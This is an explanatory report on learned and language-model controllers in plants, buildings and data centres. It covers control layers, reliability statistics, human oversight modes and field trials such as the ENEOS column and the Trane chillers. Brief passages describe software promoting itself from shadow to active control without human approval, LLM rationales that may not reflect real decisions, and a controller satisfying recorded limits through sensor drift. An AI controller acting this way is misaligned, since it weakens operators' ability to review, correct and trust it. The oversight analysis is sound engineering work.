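# AI controllers in factories and service facilities: reliability and human oversight

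## What a learned controller does in a plant or building

A learned controller gets its behaviour from training on data or simulation, while a conventional one follows rules or equations that engineers wrote. Both read sensors in a chemical plant, a data centre or an office building and decide how far to open a valve, how fast to run a fan or which machine to switch on. Conventional controllers are arranged in layers, and a learned controller either replaces one layer or is added above another. Its position in these layers largely determines how much damage a wrong decision can do.

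A chiller plant cools the water that carries heat out of a large building. Fans blow indoor air across coils filled with the chilled water, which absorbs heat and returns to the chiller. The chiller, a large refrigeration machine, moves that heat into a second water loop, and outdoor cooling towers release it by evaporation. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) worked with the equipment maker Trane to put a learned controller in charge of two such plants, as they report in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*.

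A distillation column is a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture. Heat at the bottom drives vapour up through a stack of trays, the component that boils more easily collects at the top, and part of the condensed liquid runs back down. Purity at each end depends on how fast the liquid at the bottom boils and how much condensed liquid runs back, and changing either one shifts both purities. ENEOS Materials, a Japanese chemical company, has run a learned controller on a real column. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) uses a simulated 40-stage column whose two purities interact so strongly that engineers cannot treat them as separate control problems.

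### The layers of control

The lowest level of control consists of sensors, which measure temperature, pressure, flow or composition, and actuators, the valves, pumps and fans that change them. A PID loop connects the two. It compares a measurement with its target value, the setpoint, and corrects according to the present error, the error accumulated so far and the rate at which the error is changing. Correcting only in proportion to the present error would leave the measurement slightly off target, so the loop also uses the accumulated error. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) reports that building technicians usually leave out the rate-of-change term because heating and cooling systems respond too slowly for it to help.

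A PID loop holds whatever target it receives, right or wrong, and the supervisory layer chooses that target. In a chiller plant, this layer is usually a set of rules, called the "sequence of operations", that determines which chillers run and how cold the water should be. The rules sit in the building management system, the software that runs the building's equipment. On a column, the layer may be model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly optimises a short plan of actions using an explicit model of the process and its limits. The layers also run at different speeds. In the simulated chemical plant in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026), the lower loops act every 36 seconds and the supervisor acts at most once every fifteen minutes.

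When a disturbance pushes the process outside what these layers can handle, an alarm calls an operator. If the process still reaches a set limit, interlocks stop or block equipment whatever the controller commands. Those in Alhazmi's plant halt production if the reactor reaches a gauge pressure of 3,000 kilopascals or a temperature of 175 °C. On a real site, these functions belong to a safety system separate from ordinary control. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, calls for enough independence between the two systems that one fault does not disable both. This applies to anything they share, including power supplies and maintenance procedures. For example, if the controller and the interlock read the same pressure sensor and it sticks at a low value, the controller will raise the pressure and the interlock will not trip.

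### Setpoints or actuators

Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues list four ways to connect a learned controller to a building's controls. The controller can retune a PID loop, replace the loop and command the actuator, work jointly with MPC, or write setpoints. These options place different requirements on the plant, and the difference is greatest between writing setpoints and commanding the actuator.

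The chiller controller of Luo and colleagues mostly writes setpoints, though it can also switch equipment on and off. If it sets the water temperature two degrees too high, the lower-level control loops still hold the plant steady at that wrong temperature, and the building warms slowly enough for someone to notice. The building management system also checks each command and can alter it before the equipment receives it.

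Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, built a controller for hotels that directly sets the position of each chilled-water valve. No lower-level control loop corrects its mistakes, so the designers added a fixed rule that a valve may move by at most ten percentage points every five minutes. A valve therefore takes at least fifty minutes to go from closed to fully open. The rule slows the effects of a bad policy but does not correct the policy, so a valve can still end up closed when it should be open.

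Having a learned controller choose setpoints is only somewhat safer than having it control the plant directly. Rosenthal points out that a pair of purity targets can look reasonable and still lead the column into an unsafe state a few cycles later. Setpoints also have a drawback. *Hierarchical RL-MPC for Demand Response Scheduling* (2025) formulates control of one process both ways, and only the version that passes setpoints to a lower-level MPC needs a linear model of the plant.

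### The reinforcement learning problem

Most of these controllers come from reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a policy to maximise a numerical reward over time. The *state* is what the controller receives at each step; for Luo and colleagues it was 50 sensor values and equipment readings every five minutes. The *action* is what it sends back, in their case twelve values. The *reward* scores the result, and theirs was the energy the plant used in those five minutes with a minus sign in front. A *constraint* is a limit that the controller must respect while it pursues the reward, such as a maximum water temperature. The *policy* is the function that maps states to actions. In the standard form, which Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, write with costs in place of rewards, the problem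 is:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,c_i(s_t,a_t)\right]\le\kappa_i,\quad i=1,\dots,m$$

π is the policy, and 𝔼 with subscript π is the average over all the runs it could produce, which differ with weather and demand. The index t counts decision steps up to the horizon T, s and a are the state and action at each step, and r is the reward. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. Each c is the penalty for breaking limit i, for example 1 for every step in which the water is too warm and 0 otherwise. κ is the total penalty allowed for that limit, and m is the number of limits.

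The constraint applies to an average, so a limit of one breach a day permits nine clean days followed by a day with ten breaches. Bloor and colleagues distinguish this statistical safety from hard safety, which holds at every step. They also distinguish safety during training from safety after it. Process plants typically need hard safety in both phases, but the standard methods mostly provide statistical safety after training.

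Luo and colleagues used a more cautious method. At each step their software samples about 100,000 permitted actions, discards those that its neural networks predict will break a limit, and picks one of the rest, usually the one with the lowest predicted energy use. The limits hold if the predictions are right, but they found it impossible to guarantee limits on future measurements outright.

The reward needs to be designed as carefully as the constraints, because training reinforces any behaviour that raises the reward, even if the designers did not intend it. Ali and colleagues penalise energy use above a target but give no bonus for using less than the target. With such a bonus, the controller would score well by keeping a valve closed while the rooms overheated.

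### Three ways to train

Training a controller in a simulator puts no equipment at risk, but running it in a plant that differs from the simulator does. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) describes a policy that learned in a digital twin, a simulation matched to a particular building, and then controlled the heating in a real home in Madrid with no further training. The policy kept the rooms comfortable with few lapses, but the twin had modeled heat from sunshine poorly, and the trial took place in a sunny spring.

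Ali and colleagues built a simulator from a hotel's records, but for some units it misrepresented the effect of opening the cooling valve. The existing controller opened the valve whenever a room was hot, so the records contained many hot rooms with open valves. The simulator reproduced this correlation instead of the cooling that opening the valve causes. The team patched the simulator unit by unit and eventually dropped it.

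A controller can also learn directly from operating records, without experimenting on the equipment, but those records cover a limited range of conditions. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) explains that data centres run by fixed rules visit few states and try few actions. A policy can then learn to choose an action because no data contradict an optimistic estimate of its effects, a problem Bloor and colleagues call extrapolation error. The usual remedy is to penalise unfamiliar actions during training, while Ali and colleagues instead keep each new policy close to the one already installed. Both methods make the policy more predictable but leave less room for it to improve on its predecessor.

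Learning on live equipment removes the mismatch but exposes the plant and its occupants to the controller's experiments. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) lists discomfort, wasted energy and strain on equipment among the risks. Luo and colleagues limited the experimentation. They began with recorded data, retrained the controller every day on everything collected so far, and let it occasionally choose an action whose outcome was uncertain, provided the action was predicted to stay within limits. They collected only about 10,000 examples a month. Daily retraining also complicates verification, because the policy running on Friday differs slightly from the one engineers tested on Monday.

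### Language models as supervisors

An LLM supervisor is a large language model that proposes targets for lower-level controllers at intervals of minutes. An RL policy learns by practising on one plant or a model of it, whereas the language model relies on general training and a description of the plant in its instructions. Alhazmi used no plant-specific training or worked examples, and moving the supervisor to another process would mean rewriting only the plant description. Alhazmi's supervisor selects one of twelve diagnoses and one permitted action, such as a setpoint change, an approved procedure or an orderly shutdown, but cannot move a valve itself.

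Rosenthal's supervisor sends two purity targets every five minutes with a written rationale that an engineer can read, whereas an RL policy provides only its weights. The rationale may not be the real cause of the choice, and Rosenthal bases the safety case on a separate runtime guard that checks each proposal and can block it. Language models also add a reliability problem, because a supplier can update a hosted commercial model without notice, which changes the plant's supervisor even though nobody on site changed anything.

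When the simulated column had to reach new targets away from its normal operating point, the supervisor's accumulated error was, in the best regions, at most about 0.36 times that of MPC alone. But its error was about ten times larger when the task was to hold the column steady against disturbances. These results suggest using such a supervisor to plan above a fast controller rather than to replace one. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes research in which language models do choose actions directly, including thermostat and fan settings. In a 2026 review of 66 studies, cited by Ali and colleagues, Neubauer and colleagues found that language models were still at the research stage as autonomous controllers for buildings.

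### Reliability, safety and shared equipment

A controller is reliable if it performs as intended over time, and safe if it doesn't cause harm. One that shuts down a production line every night may be safe, but it isn't reliable. Alhazmi found that looking only at how many interlock trips were avoided hid differences in broken limits and lost production, and so scores each 48-hour run separately for safety and for whether the plant kept operating. The two scores are connected because an emergency shutdown itself puts equipment at risk.

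Shutting down is even less suitable as a fallback where people depend on the equipment. In the trials of Luo and colleagues, one plant cooled several university buildings and the other cooled a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Water that is cold enough for the shops may be too warm for the clinic, but a reward based on total energy doesn't measure whether each user gets enough cooling. Adding comfort to the reward helps only partly. In a common form that Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues give, the penalty adds up the degrees by which each zone misses its comfort range, so one room four degrees too hot gets the same penalty as four rooms one degree too hot. If the one room is in the clinic, engineers have to give it a separate limit or a heavier weight. Users may also share pipework, so when one valve moves, the pressure at the others changes, they move in response, and the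 whole circuit can keep oscillating.

Engineers quantify the dependability of safety functions. HSE defines safety integrity as the probability that a system will perform its safety function when required, under all stated conditions and within a stated period. The standard IEC 61508 grades it in four safety integrity levels (SILs), each of which limits how often the function may fail dangerously. For a function that works continuously, SIL 1, the lowest level, means at least 10⁻⁶ and less than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in every 11 to 114 years of continuous running. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) and the testing company Intertek (2026) both give this hourly range.

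A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a complete safety function, from sensor to final valve, so a learned policy cannot have one by itself. The UK Health and Safety Executive credits a control system outside the safety regime with a failure rate no lower than 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is where SIL 1 begins. That limit applies to a learned controller in the ordinary control layer, however well it has run, so the protection has to come from something other than the controller.

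### Three modes of oversight

A person can approve each action before it takes effect, but whether this is practical depends on the number of actions. Alhazmi's supervisor makes at most twelve decisions in 48 hours, so an operator could read every one. Rosenthal's makes 288 a day. The hotel controller of Ali and colleagues sets valve positions for 104 units every five minutes, or about 30,000 a day, which is too many for anyone to approve individually with any attention.

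The alternative for fast or numerous decisions is to let the controller act by itself while an operator watches the displays, answers alarms and takes over when something looks wrong. HSE typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to act correctly one time in ten when action is needed, and one time in a hundred at best. If a site relies on an alarm and the operator's response to cut a risk more than tenfold, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats the whole chain, including the operator, as a safety instrumented system.

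Reviewing afterwards means reading the logs once the actions are done. It suits slow processes in which mistakes are easy to reverse. A safer alternative is shadow mode, in which the software records the controller's decisions but nothing carries them out. *LC-Opt* (2025), on liquid cooling in data centres, describes a plan to move from simulation to a test rig, then to shadow mode, and then to supervised control of non-critical equipment. Shadow mode cannot show how the building would have responded to the controller's decisions. A controller can also leave shadow mode without a person's approval. In the hotel system, an operator can promote a unit to active control, or the software can do so after at least five hours in shadow if it predicts comfort violations less than 40 per cent of the time. The design also lets a newly trained policy replace the old one overnight, in which case the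 engineer who reads the log in the morning is reviewing decisions by a policy no longer in use.

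## Operating records from plants and data centres

Few learned controllers have a public record of several years of routine use. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) reports very few studies of reinforcement learning (RL) on real industrial energy equipment, and *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* describes the use of RL in production-scale data centres as still at an early stage. One of the best-documented exceptions is the controller on a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber.

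### The ENEOS Materials column

The column separates butadiene from other hydrocarbons that boil at nearly the same temperature. It is heated by waste heat and steam, so using more waste heat reduces the steam it needs. The liquid level also has to stay steady because fluctuations harm the product, but rain and sudden changes in air temperature disturb it. The plant had tried PID loops and advanced process control, a model-based layer that gives those loops their setpoints, but neither could do the whole job. Operators therefore adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. The article reports a talk by ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura at the 2026 user conference of Yokogawa, which supplied the learned controller and sponsored the article.

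The project began in August 2020, when the plant still belonged to the chemical company JSR. Engineers built a simulator of the column and trained an RL policy in it. They compared the policy with live data and with past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong (Yokogawa, 2022). Experienced operators judged whether the policy's instructions were satisfactory. The engineers went back to training if they could not explain what the policy was doing or could not see a clear energy benefit.

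For the next six months, operators read the policy's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's control system. This gave better evidence than shadow mode would have, because the real column responded to the accepted recommendations. It was also practical, since a person can consider one decision every 15 minutes. If the recommendations came as often as the operators' earlier adjustments, the staff reviewed roughly 17,000. Neither Control Global nor Yokogawa reports how many the operators rejected, which would have been one of the most useful figures from the project.

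The controller set the two valves itself for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. No operator took over, and all the product met its specification. The controller resumed work after a maintenance shutdown and ran for most of the following year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C and the feed changed daily. ENEOS Materials then formally adopted it, as Yokogawa (2023) announced. By 2026 it had been in use for more than four years, and Sakura reported no problems related to the model.

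Both companies reported a steam saving of about 40 per cent compared with manual control. A footnote in Yokogawa's 2023 announcement limits this figure to the steam that the plant had used to maintain the liquid level, so the percentage saving for the whole column may be smaller. The comparison also doesn't show that RL would beat a well-tuned conventional controller on a column where one already works, and Sakura said the company had deliberately avoided such columns.

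The controller commands the valves directly, with no lower-level control loop to correct it, so the plant kept several safeguards around it. Fixed rules limit what it can do. The alarms, interlocks and other safety systems stayed active, and operators can switch the controller off and return to ordinary control. The companies also planned how staff would respond if it malfunctioned. A bad decision would therefore probably trigger an alarm or a shutdown before it caused an accident. For this reason, a count of alarms and interlock trips would be better evidence of how well the controller works than the absence of accidents, but the companies have not published one.

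Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an interview with the plant's staff, includes a detail missing from the announcements. During the 35 days, operators telephoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. They evidently left it running, and the product was good, so the controller was probably right. But the absence of manual takeovers depended partly on the advice the operators received, not just on how the controller behaved.

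The interview also suggests that different versions of the model controlled the plant during the 840 hours and in the years after, so the figure of four years may not describe a single version. A more stable version started work in April 2022, after the maintenance shutdown, and the staff were working on another when they gave the interview. Yokogawa's 2023 announcement lists as a benefit that the same model could remain in use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown. Both accounts can be true if the old model would still have worked and the engineers improved it anyway.

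### Google's data-centre cooling

Google reached direct control by a similar route. In 2016 it and DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings, which data-centre operators checked and carried out. The operators learned better practices from it, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But they found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and they asked whether the software could achieve similar savings without the manual work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the next version, which controls the cooling directly. This relieved the operators of a tedious task but also gave them less practice at running the plant themselves.

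Every five minutes, this system sends readings from thousands of sensors to neural networks in the cloud. The networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect temperatures and energy use, and the software picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use that satisfies the safety constraints. Eight mechanisms are meant to keep it within bounds:

- The software estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence.
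- It checks the chosen action against limits that operators have defined, and the local control system checks it again against its own limits.
- The cloud software and the equipment on site stay in constant communication.
- Monitoring continues during operation to detect any breach of the safety constraints.
- If the controller does breach one, the system switches automatically to a neutral state.
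- The switch is smooth, which prevents sudden changes to the equipment.
- The site's ordinary rules remain available as a fallback controller.
- A person can override the AI at any time.

These mechanisms don't all protect against the same errors. The confidence estimate comes from the learned system, which can assign high confidence to a wrong prediction, particularly in conditions unlike its training data. The local check does not depend on the networks' predictions, so it can block an action outside its limits even when those predictions are bad, though it cannot catch one that is within the limits but unsuitable for the conditions. Gamble and Gao do not report how often the system switched to the neutral state or how often operators overrode it, so their account explains how the safeguards were designed but gives little evidence of how well they worked.

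Over nine months, the improvement in energy used per unit of cooling at Google's data centres grew from 12 per cent to around 30 per cent, while training examples rose from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million. The baseline was the data centres' own past performance, so changes in weather or equipment could explain part of the improvement. DeepMind's later trials with Trane alternated between controllers, which reduced this problem. Google had confined the system to a narrow operating range for safety and planned to widen it. Good behaviour in the narrow range is weak evidence of how the controller would behave in the wider one, because it would reach states in which nobody had yet observed it.

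Gamble and Gao wrote when direct control had been in place for only months, so their report cannot show how well it worked over the long term. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) notes that the industry still cites Google's 2016 figure of up to 40 per cent less cooling energy, and warns that such savings are not always comparable and may be of little use to other operators in judging their own sites.

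The Google system may not have used RL at all. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) declines to count it as confirmed RL without a public primary source showing that the controller used RL and not predictive control. The published description fits predictive control, in which a network forecasts the results of possible actions and an optimiser chooses among them. Yet Rawat also writes that the Trane work builds on earlier RL for Google's data centres, and Luo and colleagues, who carried out that work, call their own RL algorithm similar to the one Google used. The distinction matters little for safety, since both kinds of system depend on a network trained on plant data. It matters more for counting successful uses of RL, since the most famous example may not qualify.

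### Robots and warehouses

Records for robots are shorter and measure something different. On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presents it as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety. The model's best-known result comes from Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, where Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid robots sorted parts with a 96 per cent success rate. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that one model kept track of the overall workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

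The robots had to take loose metal brackets from a bulk bin, in the order the production line needed them, and put them into the right containers. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 notes in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that DeepMind did not disclose how long the task took, how many attempts the robots made or how fast the line was running. The number of attempts matters because it affects how precisely the success rate can be estimated. If the robots succeeded in 48 of 50 attempts, their long-run success rate could plausibly be between about 87 and 99 per cent. With 960 successes in 1,000 attempts, the range would be about 95 to 97 per cent.

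It is also unclear what counts as one success. If it means one bracket, and a container holds ten, then about two containers in three would be fully correct, since 0.96 to the tenth power is about 0.66. If it means a full container, the robot's accuracy per bracket is well above 96%. The consequences of a failure vary too. A robot that drops a bracket and picks it up again loses a few seconds, while one that puts the wrong bracket in a container may pass the error down the line.

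The 96 per cent success rate is a poor guide to how the model performs on other tasks. 智东西 reports in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) that, in DeepMind's tests, the model closed the lid of a toolbox in 93 per cent of attempts, took down a hanging cup and set it on a table in 75 per cent, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52 per cent. Progress has been fast, as the previous model managed 0, 29 and 0 per cent, but a factory cannot assume that a robot that sorts brackets well will be equally good at the next job.

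The Mercedes-Benz project is still a proof of concept. Apptronik and the logistics company GXO plan to put up to 1,000 Apollo robots in warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics &amp; Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). The rollout would produce a large operating record, which doesn't exist yet.

Some warehouses also depend on learned policies to order stock. Rawat describes DeepStock, an RL system that by October 2025 was deciding how much to order of every product on Alibaba's Tmall platform, held in about twenty main warehouses. DeepStock moves no equipment, and a bad order leads to empty shelves or surplus stock. Rawat's physical and design cases are video encoding, chip layout and the cooling of commercial buildings. None involves a lift, hospital or refinery, but this is only weak evidence that such deployments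 are rare, because those cases also omit the ENEOS column.

### How much a clean record proves

The staff at Yokkaichi put the reliability of their current model at 100 per cent. This may be accurate for the past, but what it implies about future reliability depends on how long the controller has run, as a short calculation shows.

Suppose that a controller fails at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour, and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is then

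$$P(\text{no failures in } n \text{ hours}) = e^{-\lambda n}$$

If λ is large, a long clean run would be a remarkable piece of luck. The usual convention is to reject any rate that would have produced so clean a run less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting the probability to 0.05 and solving for λ gives the highest rate that survives, which is the 95 per cent upper bound:

$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

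| Hours without a failure | 95% upper bound on failures per hour | Average time between failures at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 840 (the 35-day run) | 0.0036 | 12 days |
| 35,000 (four years) | 0.000086 | 16 months |
| 300,000 (34 years) | 0.00001 | 11 years |

The 35-day run is therefore compatible with a controller that fails about every twelve days. The later years of operation make that failure rate very unlikely for the ENEOS controller, if the policy stayed much the same. But operators with only the record of those 840 hours could not have ruled it out.

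The last row corresponds to 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, the upper edge of SIL 1. Showing that a controller fails less often than this would take about 300,000 hours without a failure. A company could collect these hours in a year by running 34 similar columns, provided that they all used the same policy and operated across the full range of conditions. After a single failure, the bound is about 4.7/n, so the same demonstration would take about 54 years on one column instead of 34.

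This comparison with SIL 1 is only illustrative, because the learned controller at Yokkaichi is not the safety function. A SIL concerns only dangerous failures, whereas the ENEOS record also counts takeovers, bad product and problems with the model, many of which would endanger nobody. If the controller made a dangerous move about 0.75 times a year, the four-year bound, and the interlock failed to act one time in a hundred, the two would fail together about once in 130 years, assuming they share no sensor or other cause of failure. Most of the safety would then come from the interlock, and testing an interlock is far easier than waiting 34 years for evidence about a learned controller.

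The calculation favours the controller in several ways. Four calendar years contain about 35,000 hours, but the column ran for fewer because it was shut down during maintenance. In principle, the count should restart with each new version of the policy, or at least include only part of the previous version's hours. The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful, because equipment wears, sensors drift, and a policy may work perfectly until the plant enters a state that was missing from its simulator. Thousands of uneventful hours provide little evidence about such a state. A year with a 40 °C temperature range and changing feed is better evidence than the same number of hours in steady weather, but the formula treats them alike.

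### Which records reach the public

All the main accounts come from organisations with an interest in the result. Yokogawa sells the ENEOS controller, Google's own staff described the cooling system, and DeepMind supplied the robot figures. Their numbers may still be accurate. ENEOS Materials has kept its controller for years, and a company is unlikely to leave a troublesome one on an important column to please a supplier. The larger problem is that companies have little reason to announce failed trials.

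Selection of this kind can undermine the 3/n rule even if every published figure is correct. Imagine that 100 plants try controllers that fail on average every 200 hours. Each plant has a 1.5 per cent chance (e^−4.2) of completing 840 hours without a failure, so one or two would probably do so by luck. If only those plants publish, readers will see perfect records and calculate that the controller fails at most once every 280 hours. This is misleading because the plants were selected for their good results; the calculation would be valid for a plant chosen before its trial. Nobody outside the suppliers knows how many pilots there have been, so readers cannot correct for this selection.

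The choice of process has a similar effect. ENEOS Materials looked for a column with a clear objective, useful data and frequent manual work, and the adjustments were slow enough for people to review. Those are sensible criteria for a first project, but they make success more likely than on an average process. DeepStock gives a rough idea of how large such an effect can be. In a 2024 pilot on a hand-picked tenth of Tmall's international products, the average time stock spent in the warehouse fell by 9.5 days. When Alibaba extended the system to its international products generally in 2025, the reduction was one day. Alibaba measured the two results by different methods, so the choice of products may not explain the whole difference, but a reader who had seen only the pilot would have expected a much larger reduction from the wider rollout.

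## Field trials against conventional controllers

An operating record shows how a learned controller behaved, but rarely how another controller would have performed in its place. Field trials, which run both controllers on the same equipment and compare the results, are uncommon. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, found that only 4 per cent of 2,892 papers on advanced control of heating and cooling focused on tests in real buildings. They reviewed 104 such papers, most on MPC and only about 14 on RL. An earlier review they cite found that about 11 per cent of 77 RL studies took place in real buildings. As late as July 2026, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Physics-Informed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Building Energy System Control*, wrote that studies in which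 several policies share control of a building lacked validation in real buildings.

Two controllers cannot run the same equipment at the same time, so when they are tested in turn, the weather and the number of people in the building differ. Langner, Kovačević and colleagues avoided this problem in *Experimental evaluation of model predictive control and fuzzy logic control* by comparing heating controllers in three identical buildings. Most sites have only one building, so researchers there have to separate the effect of the controller from that of a warm week.

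### The Trane chiller trials

DeepMind, Google and Trane ran the early reference trial on the chiller plants of a university and a mixed-use building. Each test lasted three months. Control alternated daily between the learned controller and Trane's rules, so every two weeks each controller ran the plant once on every day of the week. Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after each handover because the previous controller's decisions still affected the plant. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the controllers within each group, and weighted the differences by the time spent in each.

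The learned controller used about 9 per cent less energy than Trane's rules at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. Engineers had tuned those rules before the tests, so the savings over an average plant might be larger. But Luo and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so it is impossible to judge how much of either figure could be due to chance. Alternating the controllers may also have left a small bias. If one controller lets the building warm slightly, the next day's controller has more heat to remove, and this effect can last more than two hours. Sorting by load corrects for part of this bias, because the extra heat raises the load.

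Some of the savings arose because the learned controller often ran the cooling towers harder than the rules did. The towers used more power, but the chillers could reject heat into colder water and saved more than the extra power the towers used. The savings were larger in cool weather and at low load. On hot days the equipment ran close to its capacity, which left the controller fewer ways to improve on the rules.

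### How the controller chose an action

At each five-minute step, the software worked through the following procedure:

1. It generated about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied every limit on the settings themselves, such as the permitted range for a chiller's water temperature.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes for each combination. They also predicted the highest or lowest value that each constrained measurement would reach. The ten had the same structure but started from different random weights and received the data in a different order, so their predictions tended to differ most where data were scarce.
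3. The software calculated the mean and standard deviation of the ten predictions. It discarded a combination if the mean plus one standard deviation was above an upper limit, so it needed a wider margin when the networks disagreed.
4. In 95 per cent of steps, it chose the remaining combination with the lowest mean power plus one standard deviation.
5. In the other 5 per cent, it subtracted the standard deviation instead and chose at random, with a strong preference for the best scores. This produced data about promising actions whose effects were uncertain.

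In symbols, with μ for the mean and σ for the standard deviation of the ten predictions, E for power, c for a constrained measurement and u for its upper limit, steps 3 and 4 are:

$$a^{*}=\arg\min_{a}\ \big[\mu_E(a)+\sigma_E(a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mu_c(a)+\sigma_c(a)\le u$$

Suppose one action has a predicted power of 400 kW with a standard deviation of 30 kW, and another has 410 kW with a standard deviation of 5 kW. The controller normally adds the standard deviation to the prediction, which gives scores of 430 and 415, so it picks the second action even though its expected power is higher. When it explores, it subtracts the standard deviation, which gives 370 and 405, so it favours the first.

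Only part of the system was learned. A chiller could switch on or off at most once every two hours, but the networks looked only 15 minutes ahead, so engineers wrote rules to decide how many chillers should run. The savings of 9 and 13 per cent therefore came from the rules and the networks together.

### A model that ignored its own actions

The first versions of the model had a low prediction error but were useless for choosing between settings. Trane's rules were fixed, so many settings hardly changed in the historical data. A network could therefore predict energy use well from the weather and the load alone, and its predictions barely moved when the proposed settings changed. The standard deviation across the ten networks could not reliably expose this problem either, because all ten had trained on the same records and could make the same mistake.

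The team borrowed the unit test from software engineering, which checks one small piece of behaviour at a time. They took a real state of the plant, changed one setting in the model's input and compared the change in its prediction with what experts and past data led them to expect. One test moved the chillers' temperature setpoint half a degree Fahrenheit up or down from 42 °F. Another switched the plant from two chillers to one. This switch saves energy at a load of about 200 tons of cooling (700 kW) but increases energy use at 800 tons, so a good model has to get the direction of the change right in both cases.

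The engineers eventually had a few dozen such relationships and many automatically generated tests. They combined the errors into a single score, which became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. To improve the score, they cut the inputs from 176 available measurements to 50 and gave different predictions different inputs. They accepted that this sometimes made ordinary prediction error worse.

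Even then, the model did not learn how the number of condenser pumps affected energy use. The team then trained it only on data from days when the learned controller was running, although the rules had produced about ten times as much data. The learned controller's varied actions were more informative than the rules' longer record of repeated ones. The tests cover only relationships that engineers already know, so if a controller finds an unfamiliar strategy, there may be no test for the prediction behind it.

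### Writing down the constraints

The controller had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the measurements that followed. Facility managers could easily tell whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never needed to list every unacceptable one mathematically. A rule-based controller doesn't require such a list because it never tries most of the strange combinations that an optimiser evaluates. Some limits were also complicated. One upper temperature limit depended on six other quantities, some measured and some adjustable by managers.

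The written constraints sometimes contradicted each other and left no permitted action. The system then returned control to Trane's rules, the fallback controller, and a person had to flip a switch before the learned controller could resume. The same happened if the learned controller broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance. Staff could also switch it off whenever its recommendations worried them. Luo and colleagues do not report how often any of this happened.

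The team found other overly tight limits by comparing the two controllers' decisions. Trane's rule-based controller sometimes took actions that the learned controller was not allowed to take, and at times both controllers broke the same limit. Trane and the researchers then relaxed these limits.

Limits that are too strict are fairly easy to discover in a field trial, because the controller stops or performs worse than it could. A missing limit is harder to find, because the controller runs normally and nobody notices the gap until it chooses an action that a manager would have forbidden. A trial that mostly leads to looser limits is therefore weak evidence that the list of limits is complete.

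### Sensors that drift

Each chiller measures the temperature of the water it produces, and another sensor measures the temperature of the water in the shared supply pipe. When only one chiller is running, the two readings should nearly match. During the trials the readings drifted apart, and they jumped when the chillers' sensors were recalibrated.

The water in the shared pipe was not allowed to exceed 45 °F (7.2 °C), but a chiller's own sensor read two degrees Fahrenheit higher than the one in the pipe. With a setpoint of 45 °F, the chiller therefore delivered water that the pipe's sensor measured as 43 °F. The learned controller adapted by raising the setpoint to 47 °F, which brought the pipe's reading to exactly 45 °F and saved energy.

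Whether this was safe depends on which sensor was wrong. If the chiller's sensor read high, the water was at the limit. If the sensor in the pipe read low, the water was two degrees too warm, even though the recorded data showed every constraint satisfied. The adaptation could also fail after maintenance. Once a technician corrected the chiller's sensor, the controller could keep using a setpoint of 47 °F, which would now produce water at 47 °F, until the model had collected enough data to learn the new relationship.

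Other sensors stuck at one value, gave physically impossible readings, or used different units from those in the constraints. Automatic checks caught many of these faults, but engineers found some only by watching the controller closely or investigating why the system had switched the controller off.

### Offline learning in a production data centre

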